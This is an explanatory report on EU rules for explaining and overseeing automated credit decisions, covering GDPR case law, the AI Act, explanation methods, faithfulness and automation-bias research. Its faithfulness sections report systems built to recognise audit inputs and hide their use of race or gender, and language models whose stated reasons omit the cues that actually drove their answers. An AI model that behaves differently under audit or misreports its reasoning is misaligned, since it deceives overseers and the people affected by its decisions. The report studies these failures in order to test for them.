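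But these arguments are much weaker for notices than for technical requirements. The bank does not need a standard to tell applicants that it uses an AI system, and credit scoring is plainly on the list of high-risk uses. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The legislators could have kept that date for Article 26(11), at least for the clearest uses. Instead they postponed whole sections of the Act, which was simpler but makes loan applicants wait another 16 months for a one-sentence notice.

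The European Commission's own case for the Act is also an argument against a long delay. *AI Act*, its overview of the law, says that it may be difficult to tell whether an AI system has treated someone unfairly, and that existing legislation is insufficient. If so, people remain poorly protected until the new duties apply.

The exemption for existing systems makes the delay more harmful, because providers have 16 more months to release systems that may stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. The EU could have postponed the duties but still exempted only systems on the market before August 2026. That would have given companies extra time to comply without permanently exempting more systems.

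## Explaining a decision to the person affected

The applicant who was refused the car loan may already have a right to know how the bank reached its decision, even though the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to the bank. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018 and covers the automated use of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI. Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), both about credit scores, have made the right considerably stronger than it appears from the regulation's text alone.

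### What the GDPR says

Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people from decisions that software makes on its own, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

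Article 15(1)(h) is part of the general right of access to one's own data. The controller (the company or authority that decides why and how to use the data) must give anyone who asks "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The controller normally has a month to reply and usually cannot charge. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same kind of information without being asked.

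The GDPR requires information about the logic of a decision "at least" where Article 22 applies, and does not guarantee it for other decisions. A loan officer confirmed the refusal, so the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated, that Article 22 therefore does not apply, and that it owes the applicant only a copy of her data.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting how likely people are to repay, tried a similar defence in the dispute behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy.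 It added that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the score played a determining role. The CJEU was also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it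 even if nobody objects.

The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score determined this particular refusal, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met its conditions. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that it was less clear that a score is a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The Court set no percentage for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A lender that approves one in five low-scoring applicants would therefore have a much better defence than one that approves one in 500.

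The ruling probably covers the car loan, because the bank normally refuses anyone who scores below 60 and the officer did not open the file. The bank calculates the score itself, so the concern about a gap between two companies does not arise, but the main reasoning about a score that determines the decision still applies. The applicant should send her request to the bank. The software firm only sold the bank the system and is not a controller of her data. The credit bureau supplied the payment records but not the score, so it does not have to explain the refusal, though she can ask it for her data and demand that it correct the false entry.

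In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, after finding that human involvement in those decisions had been little more than symbolic.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as meaningful

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency claimed a trade secret but lost in court in 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

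CK then tried to have the judgment enforced, but the city of Vienna decided that the agency had already told her enough. The court that heard her challenge appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

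The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. Lawyers had argued about this for years because only the GDPR's preamble uses the word "explanation" in this context. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and a controller cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

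If the Austrian court found that the result Dun & Bradstreet sent CK differed from the one the phone operator received, the agency also had to explain why. Explaining a calculation it never used would therefore not comply, however clear the explanation.

### Trade secrets

If a controller thinks that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see, but the applicant should not be left with nothing. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because a country cannot fix the result of that balancing in advance.

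This takes the decision away from the company that wants to keep the secret, which clearly improves on the qualifiers in the OECD principles. But the process is slow, and CK was still seeking her explanation more than five years after winning in court. An authority may also lack the expertise to tell whether a weight in a model is really a secret. A bank can avoid most of these disputes by explaining the result without handing over the whole model.

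Regulators are enforcing the same duty. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had automatically rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit standing and then failed to explain the refusals properly.

### Has Article 22 changed?

As of early December 2026, the Digital Omnibus proposal on the GDPR, COM(2025) 837, has not become law. It can be confused with a separate proposal on the AI Act, also called the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* gives the GDPR proposal's procedure number as 2025/0360(COD).

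The Commission wants to allow solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, even where a human could have made them. This would weaken one of the applicant's best arguments, that a bank with loan officers does not need to let software decide. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among the member states that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure.

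The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations can begin only then, and any part of the text may still change.

Changes to the right of access could matter as much as changes to Article 22, because the right of access includes the right to an explanation. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the member states want to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. Controllers can already refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, so the effect depends on how far the final text lowers the threshold for refusal. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) cites a trade union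 institute's study predicting that the package will weaken workers' data rights, and gives the example of Uber drivers who have used access requests to defend theirs.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not cover a loan applicant whose application an officer really considered, with the score as one factor among several. Article 86 of the AI Act is mainly for people in that position. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They do not have to prove the harm before asking for an explanation.

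The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The requirement to explain the main elements is broader than the GDPR, because it covers the officer's own reasons. If he refused her because he thought her job was insecure, the bank should tell her so, even though that reason didn't come from software.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
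|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | The person whose data the controller used | The person affected by the decision |
| Against whom | The controller: the bank, or a credit agency on whose score a lender draws strongly | The deployer: the bank |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones, including scores that play a determining role | Those based on a listed high-risk system, even with real human involvement |
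| Must the software be AI? | No | Yes |
| What the person receives | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| From when | 25 May 2018 | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice probably 2 December 2027 |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because it is not in the sections of the Act that the EU postponed. But the rules that make a listed system high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already covers credit scoring because credit scoring is on the list. The exemption for systems already on the market by December 2027 makes that argument hard to win, and it could mean that Article 86 never applies to the scoring system the bank uses now.

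The GDPR right and the right in Article 86 of the AI Act should rarely overlap, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR unaffected (Article 2(7), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy). The Court widened the GDPR right in SCHUFA, so Article 86 now applies in fewer cases.

Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, adds a newer right for consumer loans. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her view and request a review. The assessment only has to involve automated processing, so she has this right even if a loan officer took part. Because this is a directive, she has to rely on the national law that implements it. For a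 car loan applied for today, it may well be the easiest of these rights to use.

### Four answers to the same refusal

Suppose the applicant tries a second bank, which buys data from the same credit bureau. Its staff wrote a formula by hand, and its computer automatically refuses anyone who scores below 250:

score = 300 + 2 × income in thousands of euros − 3 × debt ratio in per cent − 40 × missed payments

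She earns €40,000, spends 30% of it on repaying debts (her debt ratio) and, according to the bureau, has missed two payments. Her score is 300 + 80 − 90 − 80 = 210, so the bank refuses the loan. But the bureau recorded one of those missed payments by mistake. With the correct record, she would have scored 250 and got the loan. The AI Act does not cover a formula like this, but the GDPR does.

She asks for an explanation, and the bank could answer in four ways.

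| Answer | What the bank writes | Does it satisfy the case law? |
|---|---|---|
| The bare formula | The equation above | Probably not |
| A list of factors | "We considered your income, debt ratio and missed payments" | No |
| Each factor's contribution | Income +80, debt ratio −90, two missed payments −80, from a starting score of 300 | Probably |
| The change that would have reversed the result | "With one missed payment instead of two, we would have approved the loan" | Probably, if the national court finds it clear enough |

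The bare formula does not show her which values the bank entered. She might put in one missed payment, get 250 and conclude that the bank had miscalculated. Many applicants would also not know what to do with an equation. The bank could fairly point out that the CJEU objected to complex formulas, while this one needs only school arithmetic. If the bank added her three values and a sentence of explanation, this answer would probably be good enough.

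The list of factors is easy to read but doesn't show how they affected the result, so she cannot tell whether her income helped or hurt her. The list is even less informative than Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weight, which an Austrian court found insufficient.

The contributions let her check the whole calculation and see that the bank counted two missed payments. They have a less obvious problem, which is that each contribution depends on what the bank compares her with. The figures in the table start from someone with no income, no debts and no missed payments. The bank could instead start from a typical successful applicant, who might earn €45,000, have a debt ratio of 25% and have missed no payments:

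| | Compared with zero | Compared with a typical successful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 300 | 315 |
| Income | +80 | −10 |
| Debt ratio | −90 | −15 |
| Missed payments | −80 | −80 |
| Her score | 210 | 210 |

Both columns are correct, but her debts seem to be the main reason for the refusal in the left one, while the missed payments clearly are in the right one. The right-hand comparison is more useful to her because nobody applies for a loan without an income. A bank that reports each factor's contribution should therefore say what it compared her with.

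The last answer is the closest to the Court's suggestion about a change in the data, and it directs her to the false record. But other changes would have reversed the result. She would have reached 250 with an income of €60,000 or a debt ratio of about 16.7%. If the bank wrote only that she needed to earn €20,000 more, the statement would be true but would not reveal the mistake. The Court said only that a national court "could" find this kind of answer sufficient, so a bank should not assume that any true statement of this form is enough.

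The best letter would combine the last two answers by telling her that the bank counted two missed payments, that these lowered her score by 80 points, and that the bank would have approved the loan if she had missed only one. It should also name the credit bureau. Her right to check whether her data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), so she should ask for a copy of the data as well as an explanation.

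### When the model is a neural network

In the formula, a missed payment always lowers the score by 40 points, but in a neural network the effect can depend on everything else in the application, and no single weight shows it. The network may combine hundreds of inputs through thousands or millions of learned numbers. The bank still has to explain the result, so it needs a method for deriving reasons from the model. Most such methods either divide the result among the factors or look for a change that would reverse it.

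The first approach is feature attribution. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced a widely used version, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the network on each and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation. They describe how the network treats applications similar to this one and may be wrong for others.

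Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a network gives a typical successful applicant 300 points and our applicant 180, and they differ only in missed payments and debt ratio. With only the missed payments changed, the typical applicant would score 240. With only the debt ratio changed, he would score 280. Each factor does more damage when the other is present:

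- The missed payments cost 60 points if they come first and 100 if they come second, so SHAP assigns them the average, −80.
- The debt ratio costs 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it −40.

Together they account for the full 120 points. But the applicant might reasonably take −80 to mean that she would have scored 260 without the missed payments, when the network would have given her 280. An attribution divides the difference fairly among the factors but doesn't predict how the score would change if one of them were different.

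The bank can answer that question directly with a counterfactual method, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). If x is her application and f(x) is her score, the method searches for the application x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is at least 250. The bank can then tell her the difference between x and x′. Someone has to decide what "close" means, for example whether one missed payment is a bigger change than €5,000 of income. They also have to exclude useless answers, such as being ten years younger.

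### Are these explanations faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its output. Faithfulness is now a legal question as well as a technical one, because the Court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". The contributions in the second bank's formula are faithful because the formula computes its output from them. If a bank uses a neural network, it has to check whether the explanation is faithful.

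The evidence on feature attribution is mixed. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer can make both methods give misleading explanations. Using real data on crime and credit, they built classifiers that decided purely on race or gender. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, so the researchers trained their system to recognise these cases and ignore race and gender when it responded to them. The explanations then often named a harmless factor as the main one. An auditor who relied on them could have approved a system that used race or gender to decide real cases.

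Even honest developers can struggle to explain a model's decision accurately. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagree about which factors mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way of choosing between them. A bank could therefore run several methods and send the applicant the explanation it preferred. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proved that, for reasonably flexible models, methods such as SHAP can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in a factor. SHAP may still be useful on some credit models, because the proof shows only that such failures are possible.

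A study by the research centre FinRegLab with Laura Blattner, Jann Spiess and colleagues at Stanford found that some tools for explaining credit models could reliably identify the factors behind a rejection, but that quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose. A bank may therefore be able to use feature attribution lawfully, but using a tool such as SHAP is not in itself evidence that the explanation is right.

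Counterfactuals have an advantage here, because the bank can run the altered application through the same model and see whether the result changes. If it does, the statement is true of that model, but it can still mislead the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, 2020) points out that facts in real life do not change one at a time. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise her income also becomes a new employee, which may count against her in the model. The bank may also have retrained the model by the time she reapplies.

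A bank can easily test any of these methods by taking a few hundred refused applications, changing the factor given as the main reason for each refusal, and scoring them again. If the scores hardly change, the letters are wrong. To run this test for a complaint months later, the bank needs to have kept the version of the model that made the decision.

### A language model's stated reasons

When asked for its reasons, a large language model will produce a fluent paragraph, but that paragraph is another output of the model and may have little to do with how the model arrived at its recommendation. If a bank had a model read an application and recommend a refusal, pasting the model's paragraph into the letter might therefore not explain the recommendation to the applicant.

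Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted misleading cues in questions, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned them and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. The equivalent in lending would be a model that is influenced by an applicant's postcode but cites her debts in its explanation.

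Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did better, though not well. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the same year, Anthropic researchers traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

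Newer models have replaced all of these and may have quite different rates, so a bank would need to test the one it uses. Much as with a neural network, it can remove the missed payments, change the postcode and see which change alters the recommendation. It should run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. A stated reason that fails this test would not describe the principles "actually applied", even if it sounds sensible. It would probably be safer to use the language model only to extract facts from documents and let a simple formula make the decision.

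### Should high-stakes decisions use simpler models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also argues that for structured data with meaningful factors, such as payment records, simple models are often just as accurate as complex ones. Her team found some evidence for this in a 2018 competition run by the credit scoring company FICO. Instead of explaining a black box as instructed, the team submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the best black boxes.

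The reply is that this does not hold everywhere. The FICO data consisted of a couple of dozen factors that experts had already chosen. A lender with years of raw bank transactions may get more accurate predictions from a complex model, and that accuracy can help applicants too, such as those with short credit histories who pay their rent on time. Simple models are also easier for competitors to copy and for applicants to game. An interpretable model does not guarantee a good explanation either, since the second bank could still send only its list of factors.

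EU law does not require lenders to use the simple model, but they must explain their decisions however complex the model is. A lender that chooses a neural network therefore takes on the cost and legal risk of showing that its explanations are true. For an ordinary car loan, Rudin's argument for the simple model seems stronger. A lender can check this by building both models, testing them on its own past loans that were not used to train either, and comparing how many defaults each would have prevented. If the neural network would prevent three more defaults in every 10,000 loans, that gain hardly seems to justify giving thousands of refused applicants less reliable reasons.

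## Human oversight that can catch errors

An explanation helps the refused loan applicant only if someone at the bank can act on it. The loan officer had that power, but he confirmed the refusal without opening her file. The file would have shown him two missed payments but no sign that one of them was false, because he and the software relied on the same credit bureau. Oversight can fail because the reviewer doesn't check the file or because he lacks the information to find the error.

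### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
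2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the credit score, the software firm could build in a warning for when an applicant's credit history is too short for a reliable result. It could also specify that the bank's officers must read the file before they confirm a refusal.

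The bank's own duty is in Article 26(2). According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act defines none of these words. On a sensible reading, an officer lacks authority if his manager reverses every override, and lacks support if he has to review 200 files in a seven-hour day, or about two minutes for each. An organisational chart doesn't show whether the person responsible can do the job, but the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies tend to point to one and assume that this is enough.

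For credit scoring, both articles apply from 2 December 2027.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would catch 40% of false matches and they worked independently, together they would catch 64%. The gain is probably smaller, because two people looking at the same match, which the system rates as highly likely, are not fully independent. EU or national law can lift the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

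### Why "remain aware" is a weak duty

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no EU law before the Act that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and they doubt that its reference to automation bias will achieve much as it stands.

One problem is that only the software firm has to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises at the bank and depends on both companies. The firm controls the screen and the instructions, while the bank controls workload, tiredness, training and whether anyone holds the officer to account. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) should oblige the bank to deal with automation bias too. That is plausible, but Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

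The firm might also try to meet the duty just by printing a warning, such as "Users may rely too heavily on this score", but that would make officers aware of the bias only briefly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

A breach would also be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision does not show that an officer lacked it, because unbiased officers also make mistakes. A regulator would need to examine many decisions and know which were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that cases would depend on expert witnesses, who could, for example, examine the time stamps on decisions. An officer who confirmed 100 refusals at four seconds each would be an easy case, but most would be harder.

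Finally, the duty covers people who trust a machine too much but not those who trust it too little. A firm could protect itself by filling the screen with warnings that its score may be wrong, and officers might then overrule correct recommendations, harming the bank and its customers.

How much the duty requires is disputed. On a narrow reading, overseers need only have the chance to be aware. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a measure that does not work should not count. They want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Their reading seems better, since "effectively" would otherwise add little, but the words "are enabled" support the narrow one.

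### How often people follow a machine that is wrong

Estimates vary enormously, partly because researchers use different denominators.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

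The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) seem much more resistant. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of those moves, 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 29 turned a wrong answer into a right one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of all 560 assessments. In many of those assessments the AI gave no wrong advice, so the rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it made the resulting mistakes larger.

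The same caution applies to more encouraging results from a trial in lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported clear harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so this harm occurred in a tenth of the cases where it erred. AI assistance still improved overall accuracy because the AI was right almost 98% of the time, leaving reviewers few wrong answers to adopt.

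The results also depend on who takes part in a study. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Loan officers are experts too, so automation bias may be less of a problem at a bank than in laboratory studies.

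The experiment closest to the bank's situation is not reassuring, though. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and others had advice from one that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind they had, warned that the biased AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic had affected the AI's recommendation.

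Participants followed the fair AI and the biased AI equally often, so their oversight did not stop the biased one from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, and some participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. The loans were simulated and the payments were small, but the participants were the kind of people the AI Act expects to catch such problems. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

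### Which errors reviewers miss

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. A loan officer would probably be good at spotting an income with an extra zero but bad at spotting that the model treats a career break as unemployment.

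Some obvious remedies did little to improve accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Requiring people to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure made them reject fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy did not fall. Participants' attitudes mattered more. Those sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

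Reviewers also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Those are the outputs for which a second opinion would be most useful.

### Do explanations help the reviewer?

The evidence that seeing the reasons for a score helps an officer find its mistakes is weaker than one might expect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the human-AI team more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

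A more recent study looks encouraging at first sight. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The other groups saw a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7 points higher than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

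Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures give only limited support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 31% with the bare diagnosis and 80% with the ranked list. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning survived a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The format clearly matters, and a ranked list looks risky, but the bank should not assume that an officer will catch more errors because the screen gives reasons.

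The applicant can compare the explanation the bank owes her with what she knows about her own life, while the officer can only compare it with the file.

### Ten fewer errors in 10,000 decisions

Reviewers who catch many errors may still do little good, because they also introduce some. Suppose the bank's system makes 10,000 recommendations a year, 500 of them wrong, and officers review every one. If they correct 40% of the wrong recommendations but also overrule 2% of the 9,500 right ones, they remove 200 errors and add 190.

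| | System alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that stand | 500 | 300 |
| Right recommendations that officers spoil | 0 | 190 |
| Total wrong decisions | 500 | 490 |

At five minutes a case, the bank has paid for more than 800 hours of work to remove ten errors. A spoiling rate of 2% sounds harmless, but it applies to 19 times as many cases as the correction rate does. In general:

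errors removed = correction rate × wrong recommendations − spoiling rate × right recommendations

Here that is 0.40 × 500 − 0.02 × 9,500 = 10. If the officers wrongly overrode just over 2.1% of the right recommendations, they would create as many errors as they corrected. The net benefit of the review also shrinks as the system improves. If a new version made only 200 errors and the officers kept the same habits, they would correct 80 errors and create 196. The bank would end up with 316 wrong decisions, compared with 200 from the system alone.

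Reviewing fewer cases can help. Suppose 1,500 applications score close to the cut-off of 60 and contain 300 of the 500 errors. Officers who reviewed only those would correct 120 errors and create 24, leaving 404 errors after about 125 hours of work. This depends on the errors being among the applications the bank chooses to review. A band from 50 to 70 would have included the car loan applicant, who scored 52, but a false record could just as easily have lowered her score to 35, outside the band.

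The figures a bank is most likely to collect, that its officers overrode 390 recommendations and corrected 200 errors, look like vigorous oversight and would hide the problem. To see it, the bank has to measure the correction rate and the spoiling rate together, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends, and compare the final number of errors with the number the system would have made alone. It should also count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately for each group of applicants. Otherwise, a total that falls by ten could conceal a large shift from errors that hurt the bank to errors that hurt its customers.

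Checking only the overrides is not enough either, because it would miss the 300 errors that the officers let through. Those errors are among the 9,610 recommendations that the officers accepted, so a random sample of 400 accepted recommendations should contain about 12 errors.

All of this assumes that the bank can find out which decisions were wrong, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It can instead have experienced staff decide a sample of cases again, without seeing the score or the first officer's decision, and check the main facts with the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that there may be no agreed right answer about fairness, since a provider's statistical measure can differ from what discrimination law requires.

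### When a person should step in

| Design | At the bank | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | An officer confirms every refusal | It can stop an error before it harms anyone | It is slow, and confirming can become a habit |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | A manager watches refusal rates and can suspend the system | One person can cover thousands of decisions and see patterns that no single file shows | Individual errors get through |
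| Review on appeal | An officer looks again when an applicant objects | The applicant can supply facts that the system lacked | Many people will not know that they can object, or will not have the time |
| Sampling | A specialist decides random files again each month | It finds errors that nobody has noticed or complained about | It corrects few individual decisions |

Apart from the two-person rule for biometric identification, Article 14 does not require any particular one of these forms of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining them according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people, and lighter supervision for other decisions.

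In the car loan case, an appeal would have worked best, because only the applicant knew that she had paid the bill. Green objects that appeals burden people who have already been harmed, and that a remedy can be slow and onerous. He is right that appeals are not enough alone, since most people with a false record will never find out. It would be sensible for the bank to have officers review cases near the cut-off, name an officer to handle appeals, and check a random sample of decisions each month. Data protection law may require human involvement in more refusals, because it restricts decisions that software makes on its own.

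### Time, authority and what the reviewer sees first

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how much people over-rely on a machine seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for the result. A bank can change the interface and whether people are accountable.

Human oversight has failed at some public authorities. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from its data protection supervisor, describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia, staff were supposed to check the debt notices that the Robodebt scheme automatically sent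 to people on benefits. But management set targets that rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

Small obstacles can also take away an officer's authority to override a score. An officer who has to write a paragraph to disagree but needs only one click to agree will disagree less often. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests this, but it also suggests that some effort prevents careless overrides. A fair compromise is to ask for one sentence of reasons whether the officer agrees or disagrees.

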